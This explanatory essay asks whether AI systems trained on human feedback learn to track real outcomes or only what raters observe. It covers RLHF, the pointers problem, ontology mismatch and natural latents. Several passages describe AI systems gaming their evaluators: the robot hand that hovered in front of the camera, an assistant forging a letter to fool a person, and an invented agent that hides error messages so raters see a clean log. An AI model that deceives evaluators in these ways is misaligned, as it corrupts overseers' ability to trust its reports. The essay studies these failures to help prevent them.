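# Do learned values refer to the world or to what people observe of it?

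## World states, observations and the feedback that trains AI systems

Developers train many AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. The judges see a video, a transcript or a test report, but they usually care about whether the robot did the job or the program works. An early and much-repeated example of how the two can differ comes from June 2017, when the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots on human feedback. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work, reports that a robot with the task of grasping objects put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

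Raters saw a flat picture in which the hand and object overlapped, much as they would in a real grasp. In the simulation, the hand was between the camera and the object and held nothing. Training rewarded such clips because raters preferred them and their preferences were the only measure of success. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, attributes the problem to the single viewpoint from which people watched. OpenAI addressed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI's post gives no figures, so the case serves only as an illustration of the problem.

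This scene illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The *world state* is how things are, whether or not anyone observes them. In this scene, that includes where the hand and the object are and whether the fingers have closed on anything. The *evaluator* is the person or program whose judgement supplies the training signal, here the rater. An *observation* is what the evaluator receives, in this case a short clip from one camera. The rater infers depth from the flat picture, and from depth infers that the hand has a grip. Depth and grip are therefore *latent variables*, quantities in someone's model of the world that the person infers rather than observes directly. Developers train a *reward model* on evaluators' judgements so that it can score results in their place. The *policy* is the trained system's rule for choosing actions, here the rule that moved the hand.

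DeepMind (2020) cites the case as evidence that human feedback can make a reward model inaccurate, and describes the agent as having learned to fool the evaluator. The word "fool" suggests more than the evidence supports. The agent found a posture that raters liked through trial and error, and training made that posture more frequent, neither of which requires the agent to represent the rater.

### How training on comparisons works

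The obvious alternative is to write a reward by hand, but this can fail in other ways. Dharna and colleagues describe CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which OpenAI used the in-game score as the reward. The boat never finished the race. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Any spectator could have said that the boat wasn't racing, which is why training on human judgements is attractive. OpenAI trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of an evaluator's time. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and thought the resulting backflip was much less elegant.

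*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind the backflip, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The RLHF method has three steps.

1. People compare results. A rater watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the pair drops out of the data.

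2. A reward model learns to predict the choices. It assigns a reward to each moment of a clip, and the moments add up to a total for the clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the model takes the probability that the rater prefers clip 1 to be

   exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent. Fitting the model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

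3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can.

The second step doesn't check raters' choices against the world state. If raters prefer a false grasp to a visible miss, the best-fitting reward model gives the false grasp a higher total reward.

These steps happen concurrently. As the policy changes, it produces new clips, raters compare some of them, and the reward model is trained on the new comparisons. Christiano and colleagues found that when they instead gathered all the comparisons at the start, agents playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Fresh feedback corrects mistakes like this because raters can see that something is wrong. It doesn't correct the hand in front of the camera, because raters approve each new clip of the false grasp.

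The same recipe carried over to text. In the work that *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes, OpenAI had people compare summaries, fitted a reward model to their choices and used it to improve the system that wrote them. By 2024, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, note, developers were using RLHF and its variants on ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude. Evaluators of such systems often miss part of what happened, because the system has searched the web or run software out of their view. (Lang and colleagues also work out the mathematics of this situation.)

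Two details of the 2017 experiments show how closely the method ties the training signal to what people observe. The standard robotics tasks penalize large torques, which strain the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because they thought it represented human preferences badly, since a human supervisor cannot see torques. This was reasonable for comparing learned rewards with known ones, but the owner of a real robot might care a good deal about worn-out motors, even without seeing the wear. The instructions also told raters to "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip," which makes labels more consistent but asks raters to ignore whatever the clip does not show.

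Christiano and colleagues use "observation" to mean what the environment sends to the agent, not what the human rater sees. In their robotics tasks, the reward model received the same numerical features as the agent, such as positions and velocities, while the rater watched a video. A reward model can therefore have information about the world state that the rater lacks. That information does not help by itself, because the rater still bases the labels on the video.

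### Values, scores and pursuits

What people's values are about, what a reward model scores, and what a trained policy pursues are separate questions that are easy to confuse.

People's values are often about the world state. Someone who wants a clean house wants the mess gone, and would not be satisfied with a robot that minimises visible clutter by hiding things under tables, an example from Dharna and colleagues. But the elegance of a backflip is largely a matter of how it looks, so a judgement of the film may be a judgement of the thing the person cares about. When a value is about more than appearances, a further problem, known as the pointers problem, is to identify what in the world corresponds to the latent variables that the person values.

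A reward model can learn the wrong function even when every label is right. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, so no rater could be fooled, and gave the reward models all the information needed to recover it. In one task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, where the distance between spoon and mouth rises and falls with the signed difference in their positions. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference turns negative while the distance grows. The reward model learned the signed difference. It predicted 97.6 percent of held-out preferences correctly, but it rewarded the robot for carrying the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the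 patient's head. The resulting policy succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, against 99 percent for a policy trained on the true reward, yet the reward model scored the worse policy at 277 and the better one at 124.

Even a correct reward does not determine what the policy pursues. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts the usual example, the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. An agent that runs to the right therefore earns the same reward as one that goes for the coin. Tien and colleagues also distinguish this problem from the one they study, noting that reinforcement learning can fail through a misleading correlation even if the learned reward is perfect.

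The word "pursues" needs defining when it is applied to a program. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treats a motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions the system believes will lead to some result X. This model predicts what a system does and does not claim that the system contains anything like a motive or a belief. In this sense a system might pursue reward itself, some unrelated long-term goal, or a bundle of habits that training happened to reinforce. Each hypothesis is supported by the same fact, that such a system would score well in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the differences matter because identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

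An older DeepMind scheme divides the subject similarly. According to Analytics India Magazine, it distinguishes an ideal specification (the designer's wishes), a design specification (the blueprint used to build the system) and a revealed specification (the behaviour that results). These match the three questions well, except for the last. Behaviour can be recorded, but systems that pursue different things may produce the same record.

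The robot hand, the feeding robot and the CoinRun agent failed for different reasons. Raters misjudged the hand, the only case where a better camera would have helped. The feeding robot's reward model was wrong even though its labels were correct. In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal.

### Divergent cases

Call a reward model or policy *outcome-tracking* if it follows the world state when outcome and appearance differ, and *appearance-tracking* if it then follows what the evaluator would observe or believe. Both definitions turn on the words "when outcome and appearance differ". A *divergent case* is one in which the outcome is bad but looks good, or is good but looks bad. For the grasping task the possibilities are these:

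| What the hand does | What the clip shows | Outcome-tracking score | Appearance-tracking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holds the object | A grasp | High | High |
| Misses the object | A miss | Low | Low |
| Hovers between camera and object | A grasp | Low | High |
| Holds the object, hidden behind the arm | A miss | High | Low |

Suppose the training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows. Both kinds of reward model then assign the same scores to every clip, so they fit the data equally well. More data of the same sort can't distinguish them, and neither can a test on held-out examples from those two rows. Which kind emerges depends on something other than the evidence, such as which function is easier for the network to learn. The same problem arises at the next step, when a policy is trained. If every action that earned reward was good and also looked good, we can't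 tell from the rewards which of the two the policy is pursuing.

Only the lower two rows can separate the hypotheses, but whether they help in training depends on who labels them. An evaluator who sees only the clip will approve of the hovering hand, and that label is evidence for the appearance-tracking score. So in OpenAI's case, once the hand had learned to hover, the training data favoured the wrong score. The white lines worked by making a hovering hand look like a miss, which moved it from the third row to the second. This removed one case in which appearance and reality diverged, but it could not show how the reward model would treat another.

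Divergent cases are also easy to overlook when they are a minority. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's work from camera images and a written instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and in some failures the robot opened the upper drawer instead. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 over all failures but 0.539, close to chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-drawer failures.

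The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure, so a high score on the easy failures hid a lower score on the hard ones. Wrong-drawer failures made up about 17 percent of failures before training. The other 83 percent, mostly attempts that made no progress, must have had an AUROC of about 0.91 to bring the average up to 0.850.

Training with Robometer as the reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, a change within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 percent of trials to 24.2 percent after training on Robometer, and to 10.0 percent after training on the simulator's record.

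Unlike in the robot hand case, the camera images here show which drawer moved, so the fault lies in how Robometer scores them. The lesson about measurement is still the same, because someone who checked only the reward model's accuracy and the rising success rate would have found nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues could count the runs in which the wrong drawer moved because they labelled every simulated run from the joint and contact states, which the reward model isn't given.

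## How people can value things that nobody observes

Luo and colleagues could check Robometer because the simulator recorded which drawer had moved. People care about many things that leave no such record. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which makes it hard even to say what an AI system should learn when it learns human values. In a later review of the post, he gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver left your name off, you would not have got what you wanted, and you might never find out.

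### Utility and the estimate of utility

Wentworth models a person as a textbook decision-maker. The person has a causal model of the world, made up of variables X and arrows showing which variables influence which. A utility function u(X) gives a number for how good the world is. The person chooses the action A with the highest expected utility,

   E[u(X) | do(A)],

which is the average of u(X) over the ways the world might be if the person does A, weighted by how probable the person's own model makes each of them.

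Most of the variables in X are latent, including those that describe trees, cars and other people. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

It is easy to confuse u(X), which depends on how things are, with E[u(X) | O], the person's estimate of u(X) after receiving observations O. Suppose someone's friend went missing ten years ago, and u(X) is 1 if the friend is living happily and 0 if not. If the evidence makes a happy life 30 percent likely, the estimate is 0.3, while u(X) is either 1 or 0 and may never be known. If an assistant then forges a cheerful letter from the friend and the person believes it, the estimate rises to, say, 0.9, but u(X) doesn't change.

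An assistant that maximises the person's later estimate gains 0.6 from the forgery, so it has a reason to fool them. A person who maximises expected utility would gain nothing by ordering the forgery themselves, because a letter they know to be forged tells them nothing about their friend. Their expected utility would still be 0.3.

A person in this model never needs to calculate u(X) as a whole. If utility is a sum of terms, one for each variable, and a decision affects only X₃, then comparing the options requires only the term for X₃. Wentworth uses the programming term *lazy evaluation* for a model that calculates a variable only when it is needed to answer a question. Someone can therefore value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger. The stranger's happiness is an input to the utility function, but no decision has ever required the person to estimate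 it.

### Pictures, actions and behaviour

The post opens with an AI system that tries to learn someone's preferences by showing them pictures from different possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. The person would much prefer a world without it, but the pictures don't reveal it, so they rank the two worlds similarly. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news coverage of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system may then learn that the person objects to news coverage of mass graves, and it would favour worlds in which killings stay hidden.

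The person in this story answers sincerely and has clear values on the point at issue. The system still ends up tracking appearances, because the rankings record the person's estimates, and the pictures contained too little information for the person to estimate well.

One remedy is to have the person rank the system's possible actions instead of showing them pictures. This elicits E[u(X) | do(A)] directly, and it solves the problem of the forged letter, since nobody would rank "forge a letter from my friend" highly. But Wentworth points out that it works only for a person with unlimited computing power and an accurate model of the world that can represent every action on the list. Real people can't trace all the consequences of a complicated plan, and even where they can, their models may predict wrongly. Some actions can't be represented in their models at all, just as a premodern thinker's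 model couldn't have represented genetic engineering. Ranking actions should therefore work well for small, familiar actions and worse as the system's plans outgrow what the person understands, which is also where the system's help would be most useful.

The model has to be accurate about the latent variables themselves. We normally judge a model by how well it predicts what people will observe, but two models can predict the same observations and still differ about the latent variables.

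Watching what people do instead of asking them doesn't help either, because behaviour depends on a person's estimates and so reflects any errors in them. Behaviour also gives no evidence of how people value things they can't affect. A donation to a water charity is some evidence of how much the donor cares about strangers whom money can reach. Most of us would also prefer that people we have no means of helping or harming were happy, but our choices can't reveal that preference.

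### When the thing valued may not exist

Wentworth thinks the system would also run into trouble if it simply optimised u(X) and ignored the estimate, although these cases seem to support doing so. His example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to be happy and would not settle for believing that they are. The problem is what the system should do if there are no ghosts.

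The variable "happiness of ghosts" has a definite role in the person's model but may correspond to nothing outside it, in which case "the true value of u(X)" has no clear meaning. Ghosts are an extreme case, but trees and people are also parts of a human model. The inputs to human values can't be complete descriptions of physical reality, because people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. They can't be people's estimates either, for the reasons above. The pointers problem is to say what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the variables in the person's model, and what "corresponds" means. In 2020 Wentworth called it the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

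If an AI system tries to help such a person by planning with the person's model, its plans will inherit that model's mistakes about how the world works. If it plans with a better model of its own, that model may lack the variables that the person's utility depends on. In the story of the hidden genocide, we implicitly assume that this dilemma has a solution. We can call the person's estimate wrong only because we assume that "people are being killed" refers to something whether or not anyone observes it.

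### The experience machine

The argument also requires that people value how things are, not merely how things seem to them. The usual support is a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. In it, a machine can give you any experience you like. While you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that something matters to them besides how their lives feel from the inside.

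Most people refuse to plug into the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 percent refused in a survey that used Nozick's 1974 text and 71 percent in one that used a shorter version. It is less clear whether they refuse for Nozick's reason.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story by asking people whether they would leave the machine. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you'd like to be unplugged. De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates in three groups of 24. Among those told nothing about their lives outside the machine, 54 percent chose to disconnect, compared with 13 percent of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison and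 50 percent of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick's version suggests, far more of the students should have left. De Brigard attributes their reluctance to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. This bias would also explain why people refuse to enter the machine, so he argues that their refusal is no evidence that they value reality. But with groups of 24 people, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the study can't show whether the Monaco group differed from the group that learned nothing. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that people who leave the machine lose their friends and the places they know, and that it is rational to want to keep them.

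Dan Weijers tried to remove status quo bias instead of reversing it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he argues that this bias also distorts answers to the reversed stories. As *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* describes his design, 82 people read about a stranger called Boris and said whether he should choose the machine life or the real life. The machine life was the answer of 54.5 percent, while only 16 percent of the 79 people who read Nozick's original said they would plug in. Removing other distractions from the story accounts for 16 points of this gap, and asking about a stranger instead of oneself accounts for another 12, which leaves roughly ten points for status quo bias.

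Later work has mostly changed the question. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), the source of the shorter version that 71 percent refused, compared the machine with two less drastic offers, a pill that gives pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's functioning. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) concludes that the surveys overturn the claim that the great majority of reasonable people value reality in itself. It also presents an alternative from Eden Lin that involves no choice. Two people have lives that are exactly alike from the inside, but one of them spends his in a machine. Anyone who judges the other life to be better must think that something besides experience contributes to how good a life is, and neither habit nor fear of tanks can explain that judgement. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) keeps his original view, adds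 risk aversion to the list of biases, and points to users who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

So the experience machine is weaker evidence than it once looked. Even in Weijers's cleanest version, however, nearly half the answers favoured the real life, and Wentworth's argument doesn't require everyone to agree. It can even apply to people who would plug in, because the surveys ask what makes a life good for the person living it. Someone could believe that only experiences matter, happily plug in, and still want other people's experiences to be good. Those experiences are latent variables for everyone else. The hidden genocide is therefore a problem for this person too, and so is the forged letter, since they want the friend to be happy.

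### Demski's variations

Wentworth took the name of his problem from posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Demski (2021) found that readers of Wentworth's post disagreed about which issue was central, and he tried to separate the issues. He traces all of them to Goodhart's law, which in his version holds that an approximation to what people value is almost never good enough once a system optimises it hard.

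People lack the capacity to evaluate their options properly, so somebody has to define what a better evaluation by the same person would be. Demski calls this the problem of *amplified values*. The proposals he lists include a debate between AI systems, judged by a human, in which the debaters raise objections the judge would have missed. A separate problem is that nobody can write human values down in full, so developers would have to supply a small amount of information that leads a system to learn the rest. Demski calls this information a *compressed pointer*.

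A result by the researcher Stuart Armstrong shows why it is hard to learn the rest from behaviour. A person's choices reflect values, beliefs and irrationality together, and many combinations of these fit the same choices. Someone who always picks tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose rationally, or may prefer coffee and consistently choose against that preference. More observations of the same kind don't show which explanation is right. Preferring the simpler hypothesis doesn't help either, because reversing both the values and the rationality makes the explanation hardly more complicated. People can still work out what others want, and Demski infers that they do so using prior knowledge, which developers would have to build into an AI system.

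He takes Wentworth's post to be mainly about another issue, *ontology mismatch*. An ontology here is the set of things that a model treats as existing. His example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes a range of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a cluster of problems that reinforce each other, with no single cause. If people can think of depression only as one thing and want to be rid of it, they might get help from an AI system that models all the interacting problems but has no variable for depression. The system ought to be better at helping than a person would be, but its model doesn't contain the thing it is supposed to reduce.

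Demski says the system shouldn't convince people that depression is cured or fall back on their cruder model. Wentworth suggested finding the most faithful translation between the models, but Demski doubts that a good one always exists. He would rather have a system that fails gracefully than one that acts on the best of several bad translations. His own criterion is that the people who want help should have grounds to believe that the system's estimate of depression correlates with the truth about depression, as they understand it. Correlation with their own estimate wouldn't be enough, because the system could achieve that by misleading them. People can meaningfully believe that someone else tracks a thing better than they do, as patients often believe of a good psychiatrist.

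This criterion nearly defines outcome-tracking for cases where the outcome is specified only in human terms. It doesn't include a way to test for the correlation, and the people in the example can compare the system's estimates only with their own.

Demski also revises the ghost example, which seems harmless as it stands because if there are no ghosts, none of them can be unhappy. In his version, someone's whole morality, including the rules against lying and murdering relatives, rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, this person might keep the rules and drop the explanation. They might drop everything that ghosts had justified and keep only such things as pleasure and beauty. Or they might go through their values one by one, asking which they would have come to hold anyway. An AI system that could predict which the person would do still wouldn't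 know which to act on, because the person doesn't trust their first reaction and would want help thinking it through. One commenter thought such minds contrived and not very worrying, since most of what people value, such as their families' safety, doesn't depend on any variable that a better theory would delete.

The last item on the list is manipulation. If a system aims to satisfy people's values, changing those values may be easier than satisfying the ones people already have. The later discussion of incentives to tamper covers this problem.

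### Missing referents and missing pointers

In the comments under Wentworth's post, one reader objected that it had merged two problems. Suppose you meet an alien and talk until you both agree on what human happiness is. The alien understands the concept as well as you do but doesn't care about it. The reader argued that this is quite different from a child believing in ghosts, where the concept has no referent. The alien's concept of happiness does have a referent, but the alien has no motivation involving it. He proposed treating motivation as a separate problem, and expected a sufficiently capable AI system to understand English well enough for an ordinary sentence to pick out the right concept.

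Wentworth replied that a missing referent is only one way pointing can fail. An AI system may contain a variable that matches what a person means, but the people training it still have to know which variable that is, or have some other way to tie the training signal to it. He described a system that learns to maximise how often someone presses a button, and a person who promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The system may represent exactly what the person wants and still deliver a design whose side effects the person won't notice until after pressing the button. On this view, the pointers problem is to specify what people mean well enough that a system which followed the specification would do what they mean, and getting a system to follow a specification is a separate problem.

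A later commenter thought that language models had made the discussion largely obsolete. A robot controlled by a language model will pass the butter on the table when asked, without a formal account of what "butter" refers to. This is good evidence against the worry that AI systems would lack human concepts altogether, but it doesn't address the fusion example, in which the system understands the request perfectly.

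The objector seems right that the two failures need different remedies. When a referent is missing, someone has to decide what the person's values should now apply to, and no amount of training data contains that decision. When the referent exists, the problem is the feedback. The failure of OpenAI's robot hand was of this second kind, since nobody disagreed about what "holding the object" meant. Most of the experiments on outcome-tracking also concern this kind of failure, as does the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report the information it has.

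A reviewer on the post's page calls the question important but not very novel, because Peter de Blanc had posed nearly the same one in 2011 about a single agent that changes its beliefs about what exists.

### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) considers what happens when an agent's goal refers to its model of the world and the agent then replaces that model. Suppose the agent learned classical physics and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the motion of atoms. If its programmers give it a quantum model that doesn't have atoms as basic objects, the goal no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

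An easy way to avoid such crises is to define the goal in terms of the agent's inputs. Such a goal survives any change of theory, because the agent's sensors deliver the same kinds of signal whatever it comes to believe about the world. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, one that the agent may try to manipulate. The report's central trade-off is between goals that survive a change of theory and goals that refer to what people care about.

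De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. Given a utility function U on the states of the old model, O₀, he looks for a map φ that takes each state of the new model, O₁, to a state of O₀ or to a probability distribution over several. The utility of a new state is then U(φ(state)), or the average of U if φ gives a distribution. To find φ, he also introduces a map in the opposite direction. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting directly. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensor readings. A computer search adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

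De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five squares. The second column below shows the best map from ten runs of the search, and the third shows the agent's goal after translation. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing on the third of the original four squares.

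| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility, goal "right end" | Utility, goal "third square" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method preserves the original goal, because both models have a right end and the agent can see it. The other goal concerns the third square, which in the old corridor was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left. In the new corridor those descriptions fit different squares, and whoever set the goal may never have thought about which one they meant. The map assigns full utility to one and half to the other based only on how the models fit together, so it can't account for what the goal-setter wanted.

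De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. He also doesn't say how bad a fit can be before the agent should stop trusting the translation, which is when Demski wanted a graceful failure.

The critical review of Wentworth's post proposes a different solution. Because people learn, the reviewer thinks it is better to treat them as starting with many hypotheses about the world than with one fixed model. The utility function is defined in a loose basic model, and every hypothesis must come with a map from its own states into that model. Utility then has a value under each hypothesis from the start, so it stays defined when the person learns which one is true. An AI system could use the person's utility function and hypotheses, and do better than the person by having other sensors and more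 computing power. But the basic model can never change, and the reviewer leaves open what such an agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ on what matters.

### Natural latents

De Blanc's procedure always produces a translation. A more basic question is when a good one must exist, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about this in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorem gives two conditions that Alice's latent variable, Λ, must satisfy for her to be sure that it is a function of Bob's, whatever his turn out to be.

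*Mediation* requires Λ to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once Λ is known, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

   P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* requires that either part of the world alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In practice this holds only approximately, and the theorem allows a small remaining uncertainty.

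A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk don't help predict those of a distant chunk.

Suppose a loaded die lands on six a quarter of the time and someone rolls it 1,000 times. One observer sees the first 500 rolls and another sees the rest. Each should count about 125 sixes, give or take 10, compared with about 83 for a fair die. Both will conclude that the die favours six, and their estimates of how strongly will usually agree to within a few percentage points, so redundancy holds approximately. Mediation holds as well, because someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second 500 rolls from the first 500. Grouping the rolls into halves matters because a single roll gives almost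 no information about the bias, and the theorem's error bound gets worse as the number of separate observables grows.

Suppose Bob is a physicist who doesn't think in terms of bias, and his model instead contains the position of a lead weight inside the die. If that position explains all the connection between the two halves of the rolls, the theorem guarantees that Alice's bias is approximately a function of Bob's variables. Both halves contain the information about the bias, and in Bob's model they share only information that comes through the weight's position, so his variable must contain that information too. Conversely, Bob could use either half of the rolls as his latent variable. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each half alone determines her variable, which is the redundancy condition.

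Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example of a similar case. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, where 1 bit would mean having no idea. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

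The guarantee holds only if the agents already agree on a good deal. They must divide the world into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them, and each agent's latent variables must explain all of the connection between the two parts. Someone who expects ghosts to answer prayers doesn't make the same predictions as a sceptic, so the guarantee doesn't cover that pair. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observables. And the theorem proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide it. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have the hard work of finding out which words go with which latents.

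Redundancy is the theorem's hardest condition to meet for the things people value. It holds for things that leave evidence in many places, such as temperatures, species of tree and the bias of a die rolled many times. But much of what people care about happens once, in one place, like the fate of the missing friend or the name on the plaque. The theorem doesn't help someone who wants the weight in the die to be gold and not lead, since both can produce the same rolls. A successful cover-up of a genocide removes the redundancy the theorem needs by leaving evidence in only a few places.

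The error bounds are also averages. Nearly all of Carol's 0.058 bits come from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of even, and for those coins one batch gives almost no information about the majority in the other. This hardly matters to someone who draws coins at random, but it would matter if a system chose the coins and scored well by choosing ones on which the two batches disagree.

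## What a reward model learns when the rater sees only part of the result

A rater who watches a video or reads a log can report only an estimate of u(X), the value of the actual result, based on the observation O. Wentworth wrote this estimate as E[u(X) | O]. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF learns from such reports, when it produces a policy that hides its failures, and how far a better-informed training method could correct for this.

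### What comparisons reveal

A run's *return*, G, is its total reward. A rater who sees everything chooses according to the formula that Christiano and colleagues used, in which the probability of preferring one run to another depends only on the difference between their returns. Here a factor β multiplies that difference. With β = 1 the formula is unchanged, and a higher β means the rater makes fewer mistakes. A rater who chooses this way is called *Boltzmann-rational*.

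Enough comparisons from such a rater determine G up to an added constant. Each probability comes from exactly one difference in returns, so how often the rater prefers one run to another gives the difference in their returns. The constant stays unknown because adding 10 to every return doesn't change the rater's choices, but adding it doesn't change which policy is best either.

Now suppose the rater sees only an observation o, such as a log, and has beliefs B(s | o) about which run produced it. The rater then scores the observation by the average return of those runs, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is:

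   (B·G)(o) = the sum over all runs s of B(s | o) × G(s).

The rater's choices now reveal B·G, not G. Standard training treats each choice as a judgement of the run itself, so it gives a run the score the rater gave to its observation. Lang and colleagues call this score G_obs. Two runs that look the same to the rater get the same G_obs, however different their true returns are.

A policy's true value, J, is the average of G over the runs it produces, and J_obs is the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF selects a policy that maximises J_obs if comparisons are unlimited and each run always produces the same observation. The rater's beliefs can be any probability distribution, so the proof covers both careful and gullible raters.

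### A clean log

In an invented example, an agent installs a program in a single step, and the rater reads only the log. A successful installation is worth 5, and a failure with an error message is worth −5. A failure whose error message the agent has suppressed is worth −6, because the rater dislikes concealment. When the log is clean, the rater thinks there is an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure, and so scores it at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2.8.

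| Outcome | Log | True return | Learned return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | Clean | 5 | 2.8 |
| Visible failure | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Hidden failure | Clean | −6 | 2.8 |

Hiding a failure raises the learned return by 7.8 and lowers the true return by 1. The rater in this example already suspects concealment and would penalise it if they could see it. But hiding would still raise the learned return unless the rater thought that more than ten in eleven clean logs concealed a failure.

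The rater's 80 percent may have been accurate when training began. But suppose half of all installations fail and the policy learns to hide every failure. Every log is then clean, and only half of the clean logs come from successes. A rater who knew this would score a clean log at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−6) = −0.5, which is the policy's true average. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J whenever the rater knows the policy and the environment and reasons perfectly, even if the rater observes nothing. They consider such a rater unrealistic, and training makes the policy even harder to know because it keeps changing.

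### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error that raters can make. A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each error is zero if there is no such excess. A policy's errors are the averages of these over its runs.

Relative to a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs, and *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower J. In overjustification, the policy informs the rater better but gives up too much J to do so. The paper's example is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor on the details of last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

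In the clean-log example, with half of installations failing, the two policies compare as follows:

| Average per run | Shows error messages | Hides them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value, J | 0 | −0.5 |
| Learned value, J_obs | −1.1 | 2.8 |
| Overestimation error | 0 | 4.4 |
| Underestimation error | 1.1 | 1.1 |

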